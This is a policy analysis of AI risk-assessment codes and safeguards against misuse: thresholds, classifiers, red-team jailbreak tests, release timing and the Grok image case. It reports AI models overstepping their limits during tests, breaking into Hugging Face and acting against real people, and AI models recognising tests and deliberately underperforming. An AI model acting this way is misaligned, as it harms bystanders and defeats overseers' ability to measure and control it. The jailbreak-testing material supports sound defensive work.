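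The guide also suggests that managers write a policy on when to switch a system off, which is the closest the Canadian documents come to a stopping rule. Such a policy helps with systems that are already running. If a developer finds a risk before launch and can't reduce it, the only guidance is the general commitment to "proportionate measures".

The G7's Hiroshima code covers a model's whole life, with tests at several checkpoints. Repeated testing suits the technology better than a single test, because a model changes during months of training and again whenever the developer adds a tool or feature. But the code's passage on unacceptable systems is too vague for a developer to use when deciding whether to go ahead with a particular release.

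### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies went further by agreeing to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They committed to assess the risks of their most capable ("frontier") models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how people might foreseeably misuse it and how well the safeguards work.

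Each company also sets thresholds, which are levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. It checks whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if not, how close it is. The company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risk below the threshold. Neither the Canadian code nor the G7 code has a promise this definite.

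The companies that made this commitment include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only two of the original 16, Cohere and IBM, have also signed Canada's code. The UK government announced that the companies would publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The promise has gaps because companies choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and can change their approach later if they publish their reasons. The text usefully guards against vagueness by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it doesn't specify who should be able to make that assessment.

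A bigger gap, at least for everyday malicious use, is that the thresholds cover only severe risks. The invented voice app from the previous section, which helps fraudsters cheat 20 people a month, would fall far below them. Canada's code covers that kind of harm but has no rule for stopping a release over it. The Seoul commitments have such a rule, but in practice companies apply it to dangers on the scale of weapons and major cyberattacks. So in practice, neither requires companies to stop a release over most of the fraud and impersonation that worried the Canadian government.

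### How a threshold works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares several of the frameworks that companies have published. Developers typically evaluate their models during training and both before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if their safeguards aren't good enough.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a detailed example. Google published this edition, version 3.1, in April 2026, and it was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026).

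Google calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add "expected harm at severe scale". Google measures this help against a world without generative AI. Other levels cover cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research. Since April, Google has also had a lower "tracked" level for weapons, which covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

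The company then tests how close a model is to each critical level. It gives the model extra tools and computing power during these tests, because attackers would do the same. It also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each critical level, since the model might otherwise pass that level before the next full assessment.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's experts analyse the risk and draw up a response, usually more safeguards. They may also conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and move the alert threshold instead. This can be reasonable, for instance if the test was too easy, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Google was correcting the threshold or relaxing its standard to suit the model.

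Reaching the critical level doesn't stop a release either. It starts a procedure:

1. Staff develop safeguards for the dangerous capability and try to defeat them.
2. They estimate the residual risk and write a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable.
3. An internal governance body accepts or rejects the argument. Only after it accepts can the model go to outside users.
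4. Staff revise the safety case if monitoring or an incident shows that it was wrong.

So a model can be well over the threshold and still be released if the safeguards are convincing. The judgement in the third step can stop the release, but it has no numerical cutoff. Google lists factors to consider, such as how well the safeguards hold up, how many people will get access and how often people have tried this kind of misuse before.

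As in version 3.0, the list also includes what other companies' models can do. The company therefore uses two baselines. It compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model is dangerous, and with the current market to decide whether to release it anyway. The second comparison is open to the "boiling frog" problem, because the baseline rises as the models on the market become more capable.

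Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". A commentary on the new edition, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the lower tracked levels but criticises the reliance on internal judgement and calls the governance section thin. The section is indeed thin, as it is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming who can stop a release. The thresholds can also change between editions, and by Rijo's count Google had published four editions in 23 months.

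Even a soft threshold can affect a release. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model from the public for the time being and gave access only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The same day, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was "rolling out soon". Safety concerns had narrowed and delayed the release, which is more likely than cancellation when a model has already cost a great deal to train.

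### The procedure in the EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most complete procedure in its chapter on safety and security. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies with the most advanced models.

These companies deal with "systemic" risks, roughly those serious enough to affect society at large. They go through the full procedure at least once before a model reaches the market:

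1. **Identify.** The company lists the systemic risks that could come from the model, including a fixed set that every signatory has to consider, and writes scenarios for each.
2. **Analyse.** It gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
3. **Accept or reject.** It compares the result with criteria that it has written down and justified in advance. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and goes back to the first step.
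4. **Report.** It sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market.
5. **Update.** It revises the report when there is good reason to think that the case for releasing the model no longer holds. For its most capable models, it does so at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

The third step is stricter than anything in the Seoul text. The criteria normally consist of risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one tier higher than the model has reached. The company must also estimate when one of its future models will reach the next tier.

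Signatories also include a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and users who get around the safeguards. The invented voice app, for example, has a launch limit of 93%. If its safeguards stop 190 of 200 test attempts, or 95%, the app seems to pass, but the confidence interval for that result goes down to about 91%. If the company wants the lower end of the interval to be above 93%, the safeguards have to stop at least 194 of the 200. The company would need a further margin for fraudsters who are more inventive than its testers.

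The report makes it harder to hide a bad argument for going ahead. Samwald and colleagues require it to include a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They also ask for at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can examine them as well as the scores.

The company still decides whether to release the model and doesn't need the AI Office's approval first. The office may not see the full report until launch day, but a company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The office can ask for changes after reading the full report, but by then millions of people may be using the model.

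### What should trigger a new assessment?

An assessment describes one model, with certain safeguards and certain users, at one moment. For the voice app, any of these changes would make it out of date:

| Change | Example | What the old assessment would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new capability | The app can copy a voice from five seconds of sound, when it used to need five minutes | Fraudsters can work from a voicemail greeting |
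| A new modality, meaning a new kind of input or output | The app adds live video | Fake video calls |
| A new group of users | The company offers the app to schools | Pupils who bully classmates with fake clips |
| An incident | Police trace a series of scams to a rival's app | Evidence of how often such attempts succeed |

The EU code's list of triggers covers nearly all of this. Samwald and colleagues include material changes in how people use a model and in what it can do, whether from more training, new tools or more computing power. They also include serious incidents and near misses, even if these involved another company's similar model. Another trigger, which is easy to overlook, is new evidence that the original tests were wrong. For example, if a researcher publishes a simple way around the safeguards, the assessment is out of date even though the model has not changed.

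When a company deliberately changes a model, it has to finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Otherwise it could pass the assessment with a modest model and add dangerous capabilities in an update.

Companies change their models so often that a full assessment for every update would be impractical. Samwald and colleagues therefore have signatories run lighter tests at trigger points chosen in advance, such as a date, an amount of training or a step in widening access, and do more if the results are worrying. Similarly, after each round of post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, Google compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This is a good baseline because small improvements eventually add up to a large difference. If Google compared each version only with the one before, no single change might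 ever seem big enough to require a full assessment.

However, Google repeats the full assessment only if a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It considers modality when deciding this. Opening an unchanged model to a new group of users therefore wouldn't trigger a new capability assessment. This may not matter much for bioweapons, but it matters a lot for the pupils in the table, because the same model creates a new harm when they use it.

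The triggers in Canada's guide for managers are only suggestions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes regular reviews of reported incidents and a formal process for tracking updates and assessing their effects. A business that adopts both would notice most of the changes in the table, as long as the developer tells it when the underlying model changes.

### Late and missing system cards

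Outsiders usually learn about an assessment from the system card, or model card, in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. If the developer releases the card with the model, users and researchers can at least see that the company did some testing first.

The best-known dispute over timing concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Critics said the card was late and lacked detail. Google said the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model before letting people use it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

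Whether it did depends on two points that the Seoul text leaves open. The first is whether an experimental release counts as deployment. It should, since members of the public were using the model and a fraudster could misuse it whatever the release was called. The second is when a company has to publish. The UK and Republic of Korea governments list public reporting of capabilities and limitations among the practices that signatories affirm, but they set no deadline. The duty to assess risks before deployment is much clearer. A late card doesn't prove that the assessment was late, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell.

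OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, when it was one of the most capable models available, but didn't publish a model card until August. OpenAI's reason is more troubling in the long run, because it lets a company choose which models it has to report on by deciding which ones count as "frontier".

Recent practice is better, at least for the largest releases. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, is far more detailed than a short card, with sections on training, safeguards, monitoring after launch and independent outside testing. For weapons risks,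 it covers how an attack might happen and compares the model with both the critical and the tracked level.

The restricted release raises the question about deployment again. If the first users had access from the day of the announcement, they had the model for almost two weeks before Dragan and Popa's account appeared. This is easier to defend than the Gemini 2.5 Pro release, because a small, selected group can do less damage than the general public and may find problems that the company missed. Google's framework lets the company skip the full capability assessment before a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its governance body accepts the remaining risk, but this exception makes sense only while the group stays small.

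The EU code puts firmer limits on late reports, but mainly for the regulator's benefit. It allows 15 business days, about the three weeks that Google took in 2025, but a signatory would now have to send the AI Office an interim report in the meantime. The code requires companies to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

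### Why "before release" can be too late

Companies use their models internally before they sell them, sometimes for months. Employees write software with them, and researchers run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An assessment that a company finishes the day before launch comes too late to prevent any harm done during this internal use.

Safety testing can do harm too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026, without anyone telling them to. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, describes another incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During a test of hacking skills, AI agents with internet access acted against real people in ways that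 went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

The Seoul companies' promise to assess risks before and during training therefore looks more important now than it did in 2024, but unfortunately they qualified it with "as appropriate". The EU code also covers development and internal use, and signatories may proceed with either only if they find the risk acceptable. However, they don't have to complete the full procedure until they are about to put the model on the market.

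Google treats internal use differently depending on the type of risk. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that large-scale internal deployments can also pose risks, and under its current framework the company reviews high-risk internal uses of models that might undermine human control or speed up AI research. It requires deployment safeguards against misuse only when a model goes to outside users. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. Those measures may be enough for employees, but in the Hugging Face case the models did the damage without a malicious person involved.

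Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model before its release. A company that gives outside testers a few days has technically met a commitment to test before deployment, but those testers will mostly find problems they already knew to look for. More time wouldn't solve everything. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, warns that tests before deployment don't always predict how a system behaves in the real world.

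One reason is that a model may recognise a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would with real users, or deliberately do worse to seem less capable. In the first case the company would overrate its safeguards, and in the second it could miss a threshold the model had already crossed.

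Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's weapons risks now has a section called "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The EU code requires a company to allow for this in the safety margin, which covers tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. For the voice app, the margin came from a standard formula and a sample of 200. No comparable formula exists for a model that may have deliberately underperformed, so the company has to guess how much margin is enough.

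## Which safeguards against malicious use are expected before release?

Canada's code calls for "proportionate measures" from developers but leaves them to decide what those are for a chatbot or an image editor. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes only one safeguard in any detail, a way to detect content the system has made, and lists it under the transparency principle.

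American and British government bodies have published much more specific advice. It wasn't written for the Canadian code and doesn't bind signatories, but it gives a good idea of what a careful developer would do.

### What the official guidance adds

The American document is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft also known as NIST AI 800-1. It deals with the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Its examples include biological weapons and cyberattacks, but also sexual images of children and intimate images of real people who never agreed to them. The institute sets developers seven objectives:

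1. Identify the risk. Before training a model, the developer predicts its abilities from similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles", which set out who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm.
2. Plan. The developer matches each worrying ability with safeguards, weighs their costs and benefits, and explains why they should be adequate.
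3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would be dangerous. A developer that relies on keeping a model secret should build it only once the risk of theft is under control.
4. Measure. The developer tests what the model can do and has a red team attack the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the model as a real attacker would. If it has less time or skill than an attacker, the developer should make its task easier to compensate.
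5. Mitigate. The developer builds safeguards in proportion to the risk of misuse, estimates the residual risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
6. Monitor the model after release and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose. The developer regularly publishes its methods, results and safeguards, without the details that would help someone get around them.

The fifth objective is the most useful for interpreting Canada's code, because it ties "proportionate" to the risk of misuse and has developers collect evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. The institute also recommends a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks. But it doesn't specify how much residual risk is too much, and it describes its practices as examples that may not suit every developer.

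NIST invited comments on its draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* until 15 March 2025 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. The draft was partly a response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked the same month the draft came out. NIST's AI centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The draft is still good advice, but a company that follows it can't claim to be meeting an American standard.

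The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is narrower, covering only how to find out whether safeguards work. The developer first turns its policy into a testable requirement. A rule that "users are not allowed to" carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users" from doing so, preferably with a description of the attackers the developer has in mind. For the invented voice app, the requirement might be that a fraudster with a free account and a week to spare can't copy someone's voice without their consent.

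The developer then lists its safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful results from the system, some keep dangerous users out, and others keep the first two kinds working as new attacks appear. Next, the developer gathers evidence, with outsiders either running the tests or checking them, and plans regular retests. Finally, it decides whether all this is enough and writes down why. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of such an argument, written as a safety case.

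This method would expose a weakness in company announcements, which often list safeguards without saying what they are supposed to achieve. But developers still choose the requirement, so they can pass by choosing an easy one.

### Usage policies and refusals

A developer that hosts its own model has several places to put a safeguard, because every request and every answer passes through its computers. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, separates changes to the model itself from controls on the deployed system, such as monitoring and restricted access. (One change to the model, removing dangerous material from its training data, matters most for models that anyone can download.)

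The cheapest layer is the usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do. For the voice app, it might ban copying anyone's voice without consent. This could stop a pupil who hadn't realised that a joke clip of a teacher was a problem, and it gives the company grounds to close accounts. It barely affects honest users unless the wording is so broad that a satirist can't tell what is allowed. It doesn't stop a fraudster, who is already breaking the law. The policy is therefore best understood as a definition of misuse for the other layers to enforce.

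The next layer is in the model, which developers train to recognise and decline harmful requests. This works well against people who ask directly. It also takes fairly few resources to run, because the model needs no extra software to refuse.

Refusals are much less reliable against people who persist. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" in its 2025 draft and gave refusal training as its example. Some models' safeguards are still easy to bypass. In May 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested those built into DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill succeeded 98–100% of the time in every high-risk field the group tested.

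Refusal training can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. A nurse who asks about fatal doses, for example, usually wants to avoid giving one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so that score means little without knowing how often the model refuses harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that measures both. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common attacks.

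### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that screens users' requests and the model's answers. If it detects something dangerous, it blocks the exchange, even if the model did not refuse. An attacker has to get past both the model's refusals and the classifier.

The most detailed published test comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

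- A very cheap detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. It runs on every exchange and can afford to be suspicious, because it doesn't block anything by itself.
- When the probe's score is high enough, a more expensive classifier examines the exchange in context. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's first version, from early 2025, had refused 0.38%. The new system needs only 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers, which removes a common reason for not having one.

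Anthropic tested it by having people attack it for an estimated 1,736 hours, in about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight weapons-related questions in a set. Nobody found one, but the testers did find one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

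This is a good result, but a rate based on one weakness is uncertain. The previous generation had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would have expected to find about four in the new system, so finding one could partly be luck. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no one in the main test fully defeated an intermediate version, but experts working outside the test later defeated it, though only after substantial effort.

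Blocking one request in 2,000 doesn't affect all legitimate users equally either. Someone planning a holiday probably has almost no chance of being blocked, but the chance must be higher for chemists and biologists, whose ordinary questions look more like dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did.

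Safeguards work better together when they miss different attacks. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but if they always make the same mistakes, they still miss 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of the probe and a classifier overlapped less than those of two classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier therefore worked better than adding a second classifier, even though the probe needs almost no extra computation. A company that advertises "five layers of protection" should be able to show that they don't all miss the same attacks.

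### Limits on features and users

Some safeguards work without judging individual requests, by taking away an ability or restricting who can use it.

Limits on features are blunt but easy to understand. The voice app could cap the number of clips per account, or refuse uploaded recordings and offer only ready-made voices. Refusing uploads would stop nearly all impersonation, but it would also stop a man who is losing his speech to illness from preserving his own voice. A cap is milder, and in the invented example, limiting each would-be impersonator to five clips a month instead of 20 would cut the expected loss from $100,000 to $25,000 without improving the classifier. This assumes that fraudsters don't open more accounts. In practice they would, so a cap usually needs some kind of identity check.

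An identity check can require as little as a working credit card or as much as proof that the user belongs to a recognised laboratory. It discourages people who depend on anonymity and makes it harder for banned users to return. For the most sensitive abilities, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving access only to users who pose a lower risk, or releasing a model to a small group first and expanding access gradually. Google took the second approach with Gemini 4 Argon.

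These checks can burden legitimate users more than any other layer. Users have to hand over personal information, and some legitimate users will still fail, such as a student without a credit card or a researcher at a small institute unknown to the company. The benefit is also harder to measure, because tests like Anthropic's examine what happens once an attacker has access and so can't show how many attackers an identity check would have turned away.

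Companies shouldn't assume that identity checks will stop nearly all malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI models could spread copies of themselves, and one of the tasks it uses is passing the identity checks of financial services. A criminal with a model's help would have little trouble with a check that the model might pass on its own.

### Marking what the system makes

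Watermarks and similar marks help people identify AI-generated pictures and recordings, but don't prevent anyone from making them. A social network could use a mark to label a fake speech by a politician, for example, and a newspaper could check a photograph for one before printing it.

Marking AI-generated content barely burdens honest users, although some may dislike having a label on work that they only retouched with AI. Its usefulness depends on whether the mark survives copying and editing, and whether the person who needs to check it can. A grandmother can't inspect a call for a watermark while a scammer using her grandson's voice begs her for bail money. Her telephone company might be able to, if the developer of the app that generated the voice had given it a detector.

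Canada's measure sensibly calls for a "reliable and freely available" detection method as well as a mark. Still, it is odd that the code's most specific safeguard takes effect only after the harmful content exists.

### How long do safeguards hold?

A determined attacker may eventually get through, so measuring how much effort this takes is more informative than asking whether it is possible. The UK AI Security Institute measures this effort by having its experts pose as attackers, in cooperation with the companies. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

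In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing weaknesses faster.

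The comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended fields. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute also found that some recent models were vulnerable to basic attacks, and that some harmful requests succeeded without any attack.

More capable models are not necessarily safer. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, and found that the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The strength of the safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the company had put into them. This is encouraging because it means companies can choose to do better, and it also makes weak safeguards harder to excuse.

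Tests from 2026 show the same gap between companies. In July, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, all tested under the same conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defeating the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, though they may not withstand every attack.

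The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, gives an attacker's chance of success on a single attempt. In November, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, they would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on the first model and about 12 on the second. These figures are only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and a company ought to notice an account that repeatedly asks about nerve gas. Still, a safeguard that rarely fails on a single attempt is much more valuable if the company also limits attempts or watches for repeated ones.

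None of these tests measures actual harm. The UK institute points out that an answer can break a company's rules and still be wrong, or be useless to someone without a laboratory. The institute argues for safeguards mainly because they give governments and potential victims time to prepare before other developers can cheaply build models with the same abilities, some of which won't have safeguards.

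### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes, dressing them in bikinis or putting them in sexual poses. Grok complied on an enormous scale and posted the results publicly.

In one of the two main estimates, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January and another to classify the images as sexual or not, according to its article *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Staff then checked a selection by hand.

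The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million. This total is higher partly because it also includes images of men and children.

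The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because there were so few cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million figure has almost no sampling error, but it depends on what the group and its software classified as sexualised. Some of those images may also show invented people or the users themselves, so the figure isn't a count of images made without consent. These doubts affect the exact total much more than the conclusion. Even if only one in ten of the 3 million images showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

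Under the definitions in Canada's consultation draft, some of this was malicious use and some was inappropriate use. A man who digitally undresses a colleague in a photograph to humiliate her intends harm, while a teenager who does it to a classmate may think it's funny. A warning might have deterred the teenager but not the man. In this case, xAI didn't need to know either person's intent, because a system that refuses to undress real people stops both.

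The misuse was also foreseeable, because a year earlier the U.S. AI Safety Institute had named both sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images as current harms.

Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that X first restricted image editing to paying users, on 9 January, and added more restrictions after Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, called the situation "disgusting" and "shameful". Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they would block Grok. On 1 February, The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images and undress people in them.

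Even if it had worked, the paywall would have been the wrong kind of safeguard. It might have reduced the number of images and left a payment record, but subscribers could still have made them. It would have been better to switch off the editing of photographs of people until the refusals worked. Users who wanted to change the background of a family picture would have lost that option, but that seems a minor inconvenience. A watermark would hardly have helped the victims, since people already knew that Grok had made the images.

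xAI has not signed Canada's code. It had signed the Seoul commitments, whose thresholds cover only severe risks, and the safety and security chapter of the EU code. There is a good argument that millions of sexualised images in 11 days are a systemic risk under the EU chapter, but each image on its own looks like a private wrong. A company could easily have missed the problem by looking only for catastrophes.

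### What does "proportionate" mean?

The simplest reading of "proportionate" is that a safeguard should prevent enough harm to justify the burden it places on legitimate users. A single model may therefore need different safeguards for different abilities.

The ability to write payment reminders is low-risk. A fraudster can use it to imitate a bank, but fraudsters could already write such letters or copy real ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot writes 100 million business letters a day and one in 10,000 is fraudulent. A classifier that catches half of the fraudulent letters and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the honest ones would stop 5,000 fraudulent letters and about 500,000 honest ones. Although the harm from fraud is real, this safeguard would be disproportionate, because it would block about 100 honest letters for every fraudulent one and the fraudster could still write the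 letter by hand.

The ability to help with laboratory work on viruses is high-risk. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for one kind of virus experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. Most people who ask about such work are students and scientists, so blocking them also does harm. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.5% of a million biology questions, it would inconvenience 5,000 people. But a single malicious user who succeeded could kill a great many people, so a much higher ratio of false alarms is acceptable here.

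A reasonable set of safeguards for each might look like this:

| Layer | Payment reminders | Laboratory work on viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Ban on fraud and impersonation | Ban on weapons work, with clear room for legitimate research |
| Refusals | Only for openly fraudulent requests | For detailed help with the most dangerous steps |
| Classifiers | None that block single letters | On every exchange, with a second stage to reduce false alarms |
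| Limits on features | A cap on bulk messages | No customised versions without review |
| Identity checks | None beyond an ordinary account | Proof of a legitimate purpose for the most sensitive help |
| Marking | Little use, since people can retype text | Little use, since the danger is in the knowledge |
| Evidence before release | Routine tests | Long attacks by well-equipped experts, some of them outsiders |

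Some safeguards for the high-risk ability should be outside the model, where they still help if the model's own safeguards fail. An attacker has to obtain materials as well as instructions, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends that developers work with scientists on better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In a paper on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise says that technical measures need to be complemented by measures in wider society.

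Developers also need to judge how serious a failure is. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system similar to the one security experts use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. A company could then treat a jailbreak that produces one rude poem as less serious than one that unlocks weapons advice from any account. The Forum's member companies have an interest in mild grades, so someone else should check the ratings.

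A different approach is to compare a company's safeguards with those of its competitors. FAR.AI published its July results together with a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", consisting entirely of defences that other developers already use. This is a clever way to give "proportionate" a practical minimum. Companies can often excuse weak safeguards by comparing their models' risk with that of others on the market, but it is difficult to argue that a protection is too expensive or too annoying for customers if a rival has been running it for a year.

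The comparison works best for weapons and cyberattacks, which are the focus of most testing. The harm from misusing the voice app or Grok's image editor falls somewhere between that of a payment reminder and that of a virus. Such misuse can ruin someone's life but not kill thousands, and people attempt it much more often. For harms like these, companies have fewer published tests to learn from and, if Davies' 10 minutes are typical, much weaker safeguards to copy.

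## What must be done about misuse after release?

Some misuse will get past any safeguard, so the codes also cover what companies do once people are using a system. Under two measures in Canada's code, managers monitor the system, partly through feedback from outsiders, and developers record incidents and update the system. *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, an analysis from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, lists both measures as additions to the consultation draft. The government dropped a draft measure on human oversight of a system's deployment and operation.

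In its guide for managers, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests automated detection, incident response teams, an agreed way of passing monitoring data to the developer, and several feedback channels for users and "affected parties". Channels for affected parties matter for the invented voice app, because a woman whose voice a stranger has copied isn't a customer and may have no account from which to complain.

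The measures set no deadline for acting on a problem and don't specify who else should be told about it. When it launched the code, the Government of Canada promised that signatories would ensure that "incidents are reported and acted on", but the managers' measure names only the developer as a recipient of reports. Neither that measure nor the guide's advice on monitoring mentions the police. A company could close a dangerous user's account, tell nobody outside the company, and still comply.

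### From a flag to a phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describe how two large developers respond to misuse. Their procedures differ in detail, but for the voice app the sequence would look roughly like this:

1. Software flags suspicious activity, such as an account that copies 40 voices in a day. OpenAI's tools include classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.
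2. Trained staff look at the context. The account may belong to a fraudster or to a dubbing studio.
3. If the user has broken the rules, the company issues a warning, suspends the account or closes it. The user can appeal.
4. The company looks for the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones.
5. Staff use what they have learned to improve the classifiers, the policies and the product.
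6. In some cases, the company tells other companies, a government or the police.

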